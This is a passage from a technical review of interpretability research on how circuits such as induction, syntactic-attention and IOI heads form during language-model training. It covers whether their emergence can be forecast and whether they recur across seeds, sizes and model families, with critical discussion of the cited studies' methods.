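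Barak and colleagues tracked the progress with

$$\rho_t = \lVert w_t - w_0\rVert_\infty$$

which is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. Computing it doesn't require knowing which bits matter, and it behaves differently when the network trains on meaningless labels. It works on parities because the network has only one thing to learn. A language model learns many things at once, so a large change in its weights wouldn't reveal which ability was forming.

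### Blocking a structure in BERT

Researchers can also look for a structure that linguistic theory already describes. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by guessing from the attention patterns which words are grammatically linked, then comparing the guesses with linguists' annotations.

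This measure doesn't depend on the finished circuit of the model under study, but the team knew to look for these heads because earlier researchers had found them in trained BERT models.

In all three training runs, syntactic attention rose sharply within a short window and levelled off. Soon afterwards, the model began to improve quickly on BLiMP, which tests whether it prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The structure therefore appeared before the grammatical ability, but at the same time as another change in behaviour, a steep fall in the model's overall loss.

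To test whether the structure mattered for learning grammar, Chen and colleagues changed the training loss to

$$L(x) = L_{\mathrm{MLM}}(x) + \lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ is BERT's normal loss, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative one rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

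| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Penalising the structure throughout training led to worse grammar, which is better evidence of a causal link than timing alone. But Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the structure necessary for grammatical ability. The penalised model still acquired about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5 on BLiMP. The penalty also discouraged every head from attending to the words that grammar depends on, which could have hurt performance even if specialised heads weren't important in themselves.

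The strength of a model's syntactic attention structure is a poor guide to how good its grammar will be. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between this strength and BLiMP accuracy across ordinary runs with different seeds, and rewarding the structure didn't raise accuracy. A sudden rise in syntactic attention could be a sign that grammar is about to improve, but researchers couldn't use it to predict by how much.

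### How complex is a head?

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) uses the refined local learning coefficient to measure the complexity of one part of a model, such as a head. Roughly, the coefficient is low when there are many ways to change the head's weights without making the model worse. Researchers don't need to guess the structure to use it.

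Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that change the loss by less than $t$, with all other weights fixed. The coefficient is

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

so it measures how quickly the acceptable region shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. Suppose a head had a single weight $v$ and the loss rose as $v^2$. The acceptable region would be $2\sqrt{t}$ wide. Halving $t$ would divide the width by $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ would be 1/2. If the loss rose as $v^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda$ would be 1/4, and if the weight had no effect at all, it would be 0.

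Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real transformer, so the researchers add noise to the head's weights and measure how much the loss rises on average. They can also measure the loss on only one kind of text, such as computer code, to see what the head specialises in. The theory behind the estimate assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training, so the researchers trust the ranking of heads more than the exact values.

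In a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, the heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. Heads that ended up with the same function, such as induction heads, had similarly shaped curves. The team also used the measure to find a circuit they hadn't known about. Partway through training, some first-layer heads began to matter less for predicting simple phrases. Ablation and path patching then suggested that these heads had started passing information to L1 H5, a second-layer head that helps to close nested brackets.

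Here the team measured the model's internals before they explained the circuit. But they compared curves from all of training and named the groups of heads by what the heads did at the end, so they were not forecasting. A researcher who saw the same change halfway through a new run would know that some heads were changing function, but not what ability, if any, would result.

### The participation ratio

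Xu proposes a cheaper signal, which measures how varied a head's outputs are. On the 2,000 sequences from the induction test, the head's outputs at the second A form a matrix with one row per sequence. If $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along different directions, then

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

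The participation ratio (PR) is roughly the number of directions the head uses. It is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and 4 if they are spread equally over four. A split of 90% and 10% between two directions gives about 1.2.

Head L4 H4 becomes the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B.

| Training tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction score |
|---|---|---|
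| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0× |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2× |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9× |
| 6.3 | 48.1 | 171.8× |
| 300 | 28.3 | 181.6× |

The ratio jumps at about 0.5 billion tokens, but the head's induction score doesn't cross Xu's 50× threshold until the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. Xu describes this as a roughly 12-fold lead in tokens. The true lead is probably much shorter, because Xu sampled no checkpoint for this head between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. If L4 H4 was the head that had already reached 125× by 2.1 billion tokens, the lead was at most about fourfold.

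The same order held for all ten induction heads Xu examined in the three models, with a lead of one or two checkpoints. But Xu chose these heads because they were induction heads at the end of training. A forecaster would need to know how often the ratio rises in heads that never become induction heads. It rises in at least some of them, because it also rises before heads become attention sinks. Xu cautions that it signals specialisation in general rather than any particular function. The ratio gave no lead for previous-token heads.

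In Xu's companion paper, the ratio picked out the induction circuit in each of six training runs of a 51-million-parameter model without using the right answers. In the billion-parameter models, sinks and other heads rank above the induction heads, so a researcher also has to test for induction directly. Researchers can therefore use the ratio without already knowing the circuit, but they need further tests to tell which ability is forming.

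### Can anyone forecast the date?

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) stated in advance when induction would appear and then checked the prediction, which none of the studies above did for any ability. The warning signal was the previous-token head, which an induction head normally needs in an earlier layer. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and raised an alarm when the strongest previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. Howe counted induction as present once repetition improved the model's predictions by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests.

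Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm, which used an internal signal, came a median of 975 steps earlier, and runs with earlier alarms almost always acquired induction earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on the training loss, with a threshold Howe chose in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new runs. If the alarm came at step 5,500, for example, the rule predicted induction between steps 6,325 and 6,625. All ten predictions were right for a wider model with less repetition in its data, and nine out of ten were right for a new artificial language. These predictions are more precise than the usual range for such models, which was 1,750 steps wide in the first 30 runs.

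The rule didn't hold when the learning rate was halved, because the gap between the alarm and induction more than doubled. Howe then replaced the fixed gap with a proportional one, predicting that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This was right in all five runs at a learning rate the study hadn't used before, but it is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a range from about step 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the spread among the original runs. The proportional rule is therefore useful mainly for new training settings, where nobody knows the usual range.

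### False alarms

A forecast should also avoid predicting abilities that never develop. To test this, Howe trained models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The previous-token signal produced no false positives in these runs. But this was an easy test, because previous-token heads would not help a model predict the artificial language unless text repeated.

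Howe therefore designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in its own right. This time the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Adding a second condition, that the model also benefit slightly from repetition, eliminated the false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps in the runs that learned induction. However, the improved rule is no longer purely internal, because it also requires a small change in behaviour.

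The study's 33 blocked runs produced no false alarms under the appropriate rule, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The study is a single-author preprint, and Howe recorded the predictions in the project's own public repository rather than with an independent registry.

Signals that don't rely on a known mechanism did worse. In Howe's experiments on grokking, one such measure seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but on new runs it gave false alarms and mostly detected changes Howe had made to the training. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns of a related risk, that a measure may change predictably without faithfully reflecting the ability it is meant to track.

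Public checkpoints are too far apart to show how well the method works on natural language. In the Pythia models that Howe tested, the previous-token score was already 0.37 at 1.1 billion tokens, when repetition improved predictions by only 0.02 nats. At the next checkpoint, 2.1 billion tokens, the improvement was 9.7 nats. Two generations of OLMo models changed in the same order. But the models have no saved weights between those two points, so they can't show differences between runs in when induction appears. The ten-seed versions of the small Pythia models have the same gap.

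Induction is also an unusually favourable case because researchers already knew which head forms first. For most abilities that developers would want warning of, nobody knows what to look for. Measuring false alarms would require further training runs in which the ability can't form, but developers of the largest models usually train each one only once.

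## Do separate training runs of one model form the same circuit?

Every comparison between model sizes needs repeated runs of one design as a control, because the seed alone might change when a circuit forms. Suppose name-mover heads form at 4 billion tokens in a small model and at 6 billion in a large one. If they formed anywhere from 3 to 8 billion tokens when the small model was retrained with new seeds, there would be no reason to attribute the large model's later date to its size. Neither Tigges and colleagues nor Xu could make this check, because they had only one run of each model.

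### Fifty runs of five models

Van der Wal and colleagues built PolyPythias to compare separate training runs of the same model. It covers Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size has nine new runs and one original run, called seed 0, for a total of 50. Every run has the usual 154 checkpoints.

Runs of the same model size share an architecture, training settings and a text collection, the Pile. The seed changes the initial weights, but it also changes the training sequences and their order, because the training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. The 50 runs therefore can't show whether a difference comes from the weights or the text. Van der Wal and colleagues have also released six extra runs of the 160-million-parameter model, three that change only the data order and three that change only the initial weights.

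Runs of the same size reach similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often disagree about individual questions. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the fraction of questions on which two runs choose the same answer and $p_e$ is the fraction expected by chance. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that the runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak probably doesn't reflect shared skill. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all start with the same wrong default answer.

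They also conclude that the models' internal representations remain similar across seeds. Their evidence is that simple classifiers, trained to read properties such as parts of speech from the activations, improve along nearly the same course in every run. But two runs could encode parts of speech equally well in different ways. They directly compared representations only between successive checkpoints of one run.

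A run counted as an outlier if its final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. The only outliers were seeds 3 and 4 of Pythia-410m, the same two runs that had loss spikes and rebuilt their subject-verb agreement circuits. A researcher who picked one of the ten runs at random would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier.

Van der Wal and colleagues then used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers returned to earlier ones. The outliers left the normal path well before their scores fell, but predicting a run's final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so this isn't a useful early warning. Even among the eight normal runs of Pythia-410m, the timing of the first state change varied widely, with a standard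 deviation of 22,600 steps, compared with 700 or less at the other sizes.

### The wrong seed 0

At the two smallest sizes, seed 0 differed from the other runs in its training data as well as its seed. EleutherAI, the research group that released Pythia, posted corrections on its *Pythia-14M* and *Pythia-31M* model cards. Until 27 February 2026, the models at those addresses had been trained on the deduplicated Pile, a version of the collection with duplicate documents removed. EleutherAI has moved them to new addresses and replaced them with models trained on the standard Pile.

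For the two smaller sizes, van der Wal and colleagues' list of runs now has deduplicated models in place of seed 0. Their 2025 study measured how well each run agreed with seed 0, so its agreement scores at these two sizes appear to compare models that differ in both seed and training data. Two runs on the same data might agree somewhat more. The scores for the three larger sizes aren't affected. The conclusion that accuracy is stable also seems to hold, since neither deduplicated model was an outlier.

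Few of the results on circuits depend on these models. Tigges and colleagues started at 70 million parameters, and the seed studies of previous-token heads and of predictions used only the new runs. But the main 14-million-parameter analysis in *Start Making Sense(s)* predates the correction, so it probably used the deduplicated model. If so, that model would also differ in training data from the nine new runs and from Pythia-410m, which would affect any comparison with them. Baherwani and colleagues tested ten runs at each size, and their results for the two smallest sizes could include a deduplicated model if they downloaded it before the correction.

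### Similar dates, different layers

Trott followed previous-token heads through nine runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The score for head $h$ on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from token $i$ to the token just before it. Trott averaged this score over sentences from ten English stories and recorded the strongest head in each run at 16 checkpoints.

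The strongest head typically emerged between steps 512 and 2,000. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for runs of the same size and 0.95 for runs of different sizes. For comparison, if a head jumped from zero to full strength at step 1,000 in one run and at the next checkpoint in another, the correlation would be about 0.86. Runs of the same size therefore agree closely, but each early checkpoint comes at twice the step count of the one before, so the heads could have emerged several hundred steps apart.

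The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads tended to be in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, the heads showed only some tendency towards the middle layers. An induction head can use the output of a previous-token head in any earlier layer, which may be why training doesn't settle on one layer.

In larger models, the heads emerged slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak. Trott had nine runs at each size, enough to show that these differences were larger than variation between seeds would explain. Part of the difference in peaks may come from the number of heads. The smallest model has 24 and Pythia-410m has 384, and the highest of 384 scores would tend to be higher than the highest of 24 even if the typical head were no better.

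*Start Making Sense(s)*, from November 2025, is about a different ability, working out which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. "Lamb" is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The study compared the model's internal representations of the word in pairs of sentences and checked whether they differed more when people judged the meanings less related. It also measured each head's attention from "lamb" to the word that settles the meaning.

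The nine new runs of the 14-million-parameter model all improved sharply at similar checkpoints, and attention to the deciding word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

The two studies may have found some of the same heads, so this may not be an independent confirmation of Trott's result. In these test sentences, the deciding word always comes just before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary previous-token head would score highly. For the main 14-million-parameter run, the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two leading heads still attended to "friendly", but the stronger one switched mainly to "of". They didn't report this test for the other nine runs.

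They disabled heads only in the main runs. Disabling the two leading heads in the 14-million-parameter model made its representations match human judgments less well, but it is unknown whether the corresponding heads in the other runs matter as much. The ability is weak at this size anyway, since the model's representations explain 15% of the variation in human judgments, compared with 52% for Pythia-410m.

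*Start Making Sense(s)* treats the runs as having the same training tokens in the same order and differing only in their initial weights. Van der Wal and colleagues' description of the training contradicts this, so the choice between layers 3 and 4 could depend on the text each model was trained on early in its run.

The leading head for subject-verb agreement varied similarly, moving to an earlier layer in some Pythia-410m runs and to a later one in others.

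### When predictions converge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared what the runs predict. They took five runs at each PolyPythias size and measured how similar the runs' probabilities for the next token were. For a text $s$, the convergence between runs with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ is

$$\mathrm{conv}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[\sum_x p_\theta(x\mid s)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid s)}{p_{\theta'}(x\mid s)}\right]$$

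where the sum covers every possible next token $x$ and the average is over pairs of runs. Identical predictions score 0, and the score becomes more negative as they move apart. If one run gives two tokens 90% and 10% and another gives them 60% and 40%, the score is about −0.23, even though both runs prefer the same token. Averaged over 4,662 tokens of text, the score went through four phases.

| Steps | Similarity between runs | What the models predict |
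|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | almost unchanged | all tokens about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | rises sharply | each token's overall frequency, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | falls sharply | increasingly based on context |
| 2,000 onwards | rises slowly, faster in larger models | increasingly based on distant context as well |

Between steps 256 and 2,000, the runs' predictions become less alike, even though each run gets better at predicting text. Previous-token and induction heads form in the same period, so different runs can acquire the same kinds of head at about the same time while their predictions diverge.

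The runs' predictions later agree well on frequent words and function words such as "the", but on rare words they end training further apart than they started. In the smallest models, predictions never reconverge overall and end about as far apart as they began.

Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads help the runs reconverge, because the last phase begins as the models get better at using earlier context. Only the timing supports this, and according to van der Wal and colleagues, the learning rate also stops rising at about step 2,000 and then declines. Smaller updates might be enough to stop the runs from drifting apart. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the rising learning rate early in training could affect their results.

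The five chosen runs include seed 3, one of the two Pythia-410m outliers, and four of the ten possible pairs at that size involve it. An unstable run should make the largest model look less convergent, so seed 3 is unlikely to explain why larger models converge more.

### One task, several algorithms

Networks that make similar predictions can use different algorithms. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on mathematical tasks, where researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm.

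One such network adds numbers modulo 113 by rotating points around a circle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda generalised this method to other operations, such as combining two reorderings of five objects. The network represents each element $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices has the same effect as combining elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. It then scores each candidate answer $c$ by

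$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the scores are the cosines of the circle method.

Most such operations have several suitable sets of matrices, just as addition on a circle can use several frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different seeds used the same general method but chose different sets and learned them in different orders. The general method is itself open to dispute. Stander, Yu and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), studied networks trained to combine reorderings and found a different algorithm, based on subgroups.

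In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found two distinct algorithms for modular addition itself. The "clock" algorithm is the rotation method. The "pizza" algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b\\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b\end{pmatrix} = \cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

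On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, so the network has to treat opposite directions as the same answer. For 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre of the clock and gives no direction. A pizza network handles such pairs by using several frequencies, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. Its confidence in the right answer at any one frequency still depends on how far apart the two numbers are, whereas a clock network's doesn't. Researchers can use this difference to tell the two networks apart even when both answer every question correctly.

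Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture or the initial weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and that some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel. A language model might also run more than one on IOI. Tigges and colleagues measured their three ratios in only one run at each size, so the ratios might differ in another run.

Dahiya and Blondin saw an early dip in IOI performance in all ten Pythia-160m runs, which is some evidence that separate runs build the circuit in the same order. A run that learned to suppress the repeated name before it learned to copy names would have no obvious reason to show this dip. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* documents the dip in an eleventh run, this one trained on the deduplicated Pile, with the lowest point at step 2,850.

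## Do circuits found in small models reappear in larger models and other families?

The closest comparison between sizes is within Pythia, whose models were all trained on the same text in the same order. Tigges and colleagues found name-mover, copy-suppression and S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit at every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their three ratios, which measure how much of each step the expected heads account for, were high in Pythia-160m and in the larger models.

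The circuits differ in how they detect the repeated name. The larger models use duplicate-token heads as well as induction heads, but Pythia-160m uses only induction heads. Size alone can't explain this, because GPT-2 small has the same number of heads as Pythia-160m and does have duplicate-token heads. The difference could come from the random seed, since the study used only one run of each model. The ratio for this step wouldn't show the difference, because it counts both kinds of head together.

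### Why larger models have larger circuits

The same roles reappear in larger models, but more attention heads perform them. For each task, Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of nodes in each model's circuit over all checkpoints and compared this average with the model's parameter count. The correlation was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for Gendered-Pronoun.

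With only six model sizes, a correlation of 0.72 would arise by chance about one time in ten, and 0.6 about one time in five, so only the Greater-Than result is convincing by itself. The IOI correlation is also weaker evidence because it includes Pythia-70m, which has the smallest IOI circuit but never learns the task, so its circuit doesn't explain much.

Larger models also tend to have more nodes for a search to choose from. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b both have 408 nodes, so if the larger one still had a bigger circuit, the number of available nodes couldn't be the reason. Pythia-1b would be another good test, since it has only 144 nodes, fewer than Pythia-160m.

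If circuits do grow with model size, the extra heads could be redundant. Tigges and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which more heads take on the same role as models grow, without necessarily becoming more specialised. Indirect object identification probably doesn't need so many heads, since the two-head model in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* solves a symbolic version of the task.

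Alternatively, the heads could divide the work more finely. For example, one name-mover might handle short sentences and another long ones. Both heads would pass the same role test, so the test can't distinguish this division of work from redundancy.

The search could also be adding heads that hardly matter, because a head joins the circuit if even one of its edges is among those needed to reach the 80% threshold. If a larger model spreads the same signal over more edges, its circuit needs more of them. Some of the growth could also come from the method, since EAP-IG needed more edges than ACDC in Bayat Makou and colleagues' larger models.

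Ablation could distinguish between these explanations. If the heads are redundant, removing any one name-mover should barely lower performance, while removing all of them should lower it a lot. If they divide the work, removing each one should lower performance on some prompts but not others. If the search includes too many heads, removing all the lowest-ranked ones together should have little effect.

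### Semantic roles across sizes

IOI depends on a narrow pattern of repeated names. Two recent studies looked instead at semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, where, when and with what. In "The courier delivered the package to the office with the truck", the office is the goal and the truck is the instrument.

In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) extracted circuits for eight semantic roles from three Pythia models and a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters, then compared the 30 most important nodes and edges in each. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the words that signal the role. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" should continue with "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" should continue with "truck".

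| Models compared | Node overlap | Edge overlap | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14m and Pythia-410m | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-14m and Pythia-1b | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-410m and Pythia-1b | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-1b and LLaMA-1B | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The overlaps are Jaccard similarities. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models reuse similar components but wire them together differently, even across families.

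The node overlaps are hard to interpret. Pythia-14m has only 24 heads and 6 MLPs, so its 30 most important nodes are the whole model, and its two overlaps don't show which of its nodes matter for semantic roles. The meaning of the other overlaps depends on how the nodes are matched, because heads in separately trained models have no natural counterparts. If they are matched by layer and head number, agreement between heads is mostly accidental.

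MLPs are easier to pair than heads because each layer has only one, and they could account for most of the reported overlap of 0.42. Pythia-1b has 16 MLPs. If all 16 were among the top 30 nodes in both Pythia-1b and Pythia-410m, the overlap would be at least 16/44, or 0.36, even if the two models shared no heads.

The low edge overlap is also weaker evidence of rewiring than it seems, because an edge can match only if the nodes at both ends match. A node overlap of 0.51 means that about 20 of the 30 nodes are shared. If edges were spread evenly among the top nodes, only about 44% of them would connect two shared nodes. Even if all of those edges were identical in both models, the edge overlap would be about 0.28. The measured value of 0.14 is lower, so there may be some rewiring, but much of the gap between node overlap and edge overlap would appear without it.

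The last column compares the overall shape of the circuits. Aljaafari and colleagues represent each circuit's 50 strongest edges as a weighted Laplacian matrix and measure the distance between the 16 smallest eigenvalues of two such matrices. They take the small distances as a sign that information flows through the circuits in similar ways. But they scale the edge scores to add up to 1 across each model. A larger model has many more edges, so each edge tends to have a smaller score. If the matrices use these scaled scores, the eigenvalues shrink towards zero in larger models, and any two large models will look alike. A comparison with randomly rearranged circuits would show how small the distance is by chance.

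They also report that semantic-role circuits form gradually, unlike induction heads. To look for a sudden change, they fitted two straight lines to the share of importance held by the top nodes and estimated where the lines met. For three of the four roles they report in detail, the 95% interval for this point ran from step 128 to step 10,000, and for the fourth it ran to step 114,000. They argue that such wide intervals rule out a sudden transition, but the intervals show only that the method couldn't locate one. For instruments, the best estimate was step 50,000, which is outside its interval.

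Some of the early dates are also doubtful. The instrument circuit counts as indispensable from step 32 because ablating it consistently hurt performance from then on. But Fehlauer and colleagues found that between steps 16 and 256, Pythia models mostly predict each token according to its overall frequency, regardless of context. A model at that stage is unlikely to use "with the" to predict a truck or "to the" to predict an office, so the ablation may have damaged something more general.

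### More components, but a smaller share

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked how many parts of a model are needed to identify semantic roles. The model reads a question and a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" and "The dog took a long walk in the park", and a small readout trained on top of the model marks the answer, "the dog". The F1 score measures the word overlap between the marked answer and the correct one.

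Griffiths and Musolesi trained four models on Wikipedia text, with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters outside the embeddings, and also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models. With the pretrained layers frozen, their own models scored 36% to 45%, compared with 24% to 26% for untrained models of the same design. The token embeddings could still adapt to the task in this test. When they froze nearly all of the embeddings as well, the advantage fell to about 3 or 4 points in the two larger models and was indistinguishable from chance in the two smaller ones.

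They then set each attention layer and each MLP layer to zero in turn, measured the effect on finding the agent (the one who acts), and counted how many layers made up 80% of the total effect.

| Model | Components for 80% of the effect | Components in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model, 0.4 million | 2.3 | 4 | 58% |
| Own model, 3.2 million | 4.7 | 8 | 58% |
| Own model, 18.9 million | 6.3 | 12 | 53% |
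| Own model, 57 million | 7.3 | 16 | 46% |
| GPT-2 small | 11.3 | 24 | 47% |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.3 | 48 | 44% |

Griffiths and Musolesi describe this as a shift from a concentrated organisation to a distributed one. The number of components needed to account for 80% of the effect rises about ninefold, but the total number of components rises twelvefold. If every component mattered equally, the share needed would be 80% at any size. The larger models need a smaller share than the smaller ones, so the effect is slightly more concentrated relative to model size. Each component is a whole layer, so the table can't show whether more heads or neurons within a layer are involved.

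Their results for neurons are a more direct reason for caution about extrapolating from small models. In each model, they looked for MLP neurons whose activity distinguished one role from the others, removed those neurons, and measured the change in F1 for that role. They repeated this with five seeds in GPT-2 and Pythia.

| Model | Change without agent neurons | Change without time neurons |
|---|---|---|
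| GPT-2 small | −9.4 points | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia-70m | −8.3 | – |
| Pythia-160m | −1.5 | – |
| Pythia-410m | +0.5 | −1.2 |

Removing randomly chosen neurons changed almost nothing. The agent neurons clearly matter in the smallest model of each family but hardly matter in the largest, while the time neurons in GPT-2 matter more as the model gets larger. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that circuits found in small models may not keep their function in larger ones.

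The same selection method found a different set of neurons in each model, however, and took at most 20 per layer. Pythia-410m has twice as many neurons per layer as Pythia-70m, so the method may have found a smaller share of those that matter. It also chose neurons by how they respond, whether or not the model uses them. The result shows that this method of finding important neurons works less well in larger models, which is a problem for researchers even if the underlying mechanism is the same.

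Relative depth was no better at predicting which layer carried the most information about roles. That layer was 17% of the way through Pythia-70m, 33% through Pythia-160m and 42% through Pythia-410m, but 92% through GPT-2 small and 71% through GPT-2 medium.

### GPT-2 and Pythia

IOI is the best-studied task for comparing circuits across model families. Pythia's IOI circuits contain the same main types of attention head as the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, although the two families differ in training data and somewhat in architecture. The match between GPT-2 small and the larger GPT-2 medium is less certain, because some of the heads that drive GPT-2 medium's answer don't attend to either name in the prompt.

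Copy-suppression heads play the same role in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m, but they hurt task performance in the first and help it in the second. Pythia-160m does much worse without them, so a researcher who relied on the GPT-2 circuit would wrongly expect removing them to help. Model family alone doesn't explain the difference, because the heads that Gupta and colleagues studied in larger Pythia models hurt performance, as in GPT-2.

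The label itself is also broad. To score a head, Tigges and colleagues use a test from McDougall and colleagues that removes everything the head does except copy suppression and measures how far the model's predictions move. Call this change $D_{\mathrm{keep}}$, and call the change from ablating the whole head $D_{\mathrm{all}}$. The score is

$$1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{keep}}}{D_{\mathrm{all}}}$$

If ablating a head moves the predictions by 0.10, and keeping only its copy suppression moves them by 0.04, the score is 60%. A head needed a score of only 10% to be labeled a copy suppression head, so most of the effect of two heads with that label could come from different behaviors.

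Successor heads are a simpler case. Gould and colleagues found them in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues found them again in Pythia, using their own version of the test because the original code wasn't public. The test uses only a model's weights, so it is easy to apply to any model. It passes a word such as "Tuesday" through the first MLP and then through one head, and checks whether "Wednesday" gets a higher score than every other number, day or month on a list. This shows only what the head would do if it attended to "Tuesday", not whether a circuit uses the head.

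### A model with 70 billion parameters

These models are all small by current standards. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The paper investigated how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it gets from the text of the correct answer, such as "Paris", to the corresponding letter, such as "C".

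The usual tools (measuring each component's direct effect on the logits, examining attention patterns and patching activations) still revealed a small set of attention heads and MLPs that produce the answer, including some "correct letter" heads.

Lieberum and colleagues then tried to explain how a "correct letter" head finds the right option. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. They could compress all three into far fewer dimensions without making the head worse at ordinary multiple-choice questions. The compressed queries and keys seemed partly to represent an item's place in a list, such as "third item". On this account, the head attends to the third label when the third answer is right.

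This account explained only part of what the heads did when the labels were random instead of A, B, C and D. A complete explanation would work for any labels, so the heads must also use other information, perhaps about the letters themselves, which always appear in the same order in ordinary questions.

The Chinchilla study is good evidence that researchers can locate important components in a much larger model. It is weaker evidence that small models' circuits recur there, because it describes only one model and doesn't follow the same circuit across sizes. The study only partly explains what the components do. Explanations of smaller models may have the same problem, since a component's proposed role can fit standard prompts perfectly and still be incomplete.

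### Grouped-query attention

Many newer models also have a different kind of attention from GPT-2 and Pythia, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. With $h$ query heads and $n$ sets of keys and values, head $i$ computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}, \qquad r=\frac{h}{n}$$

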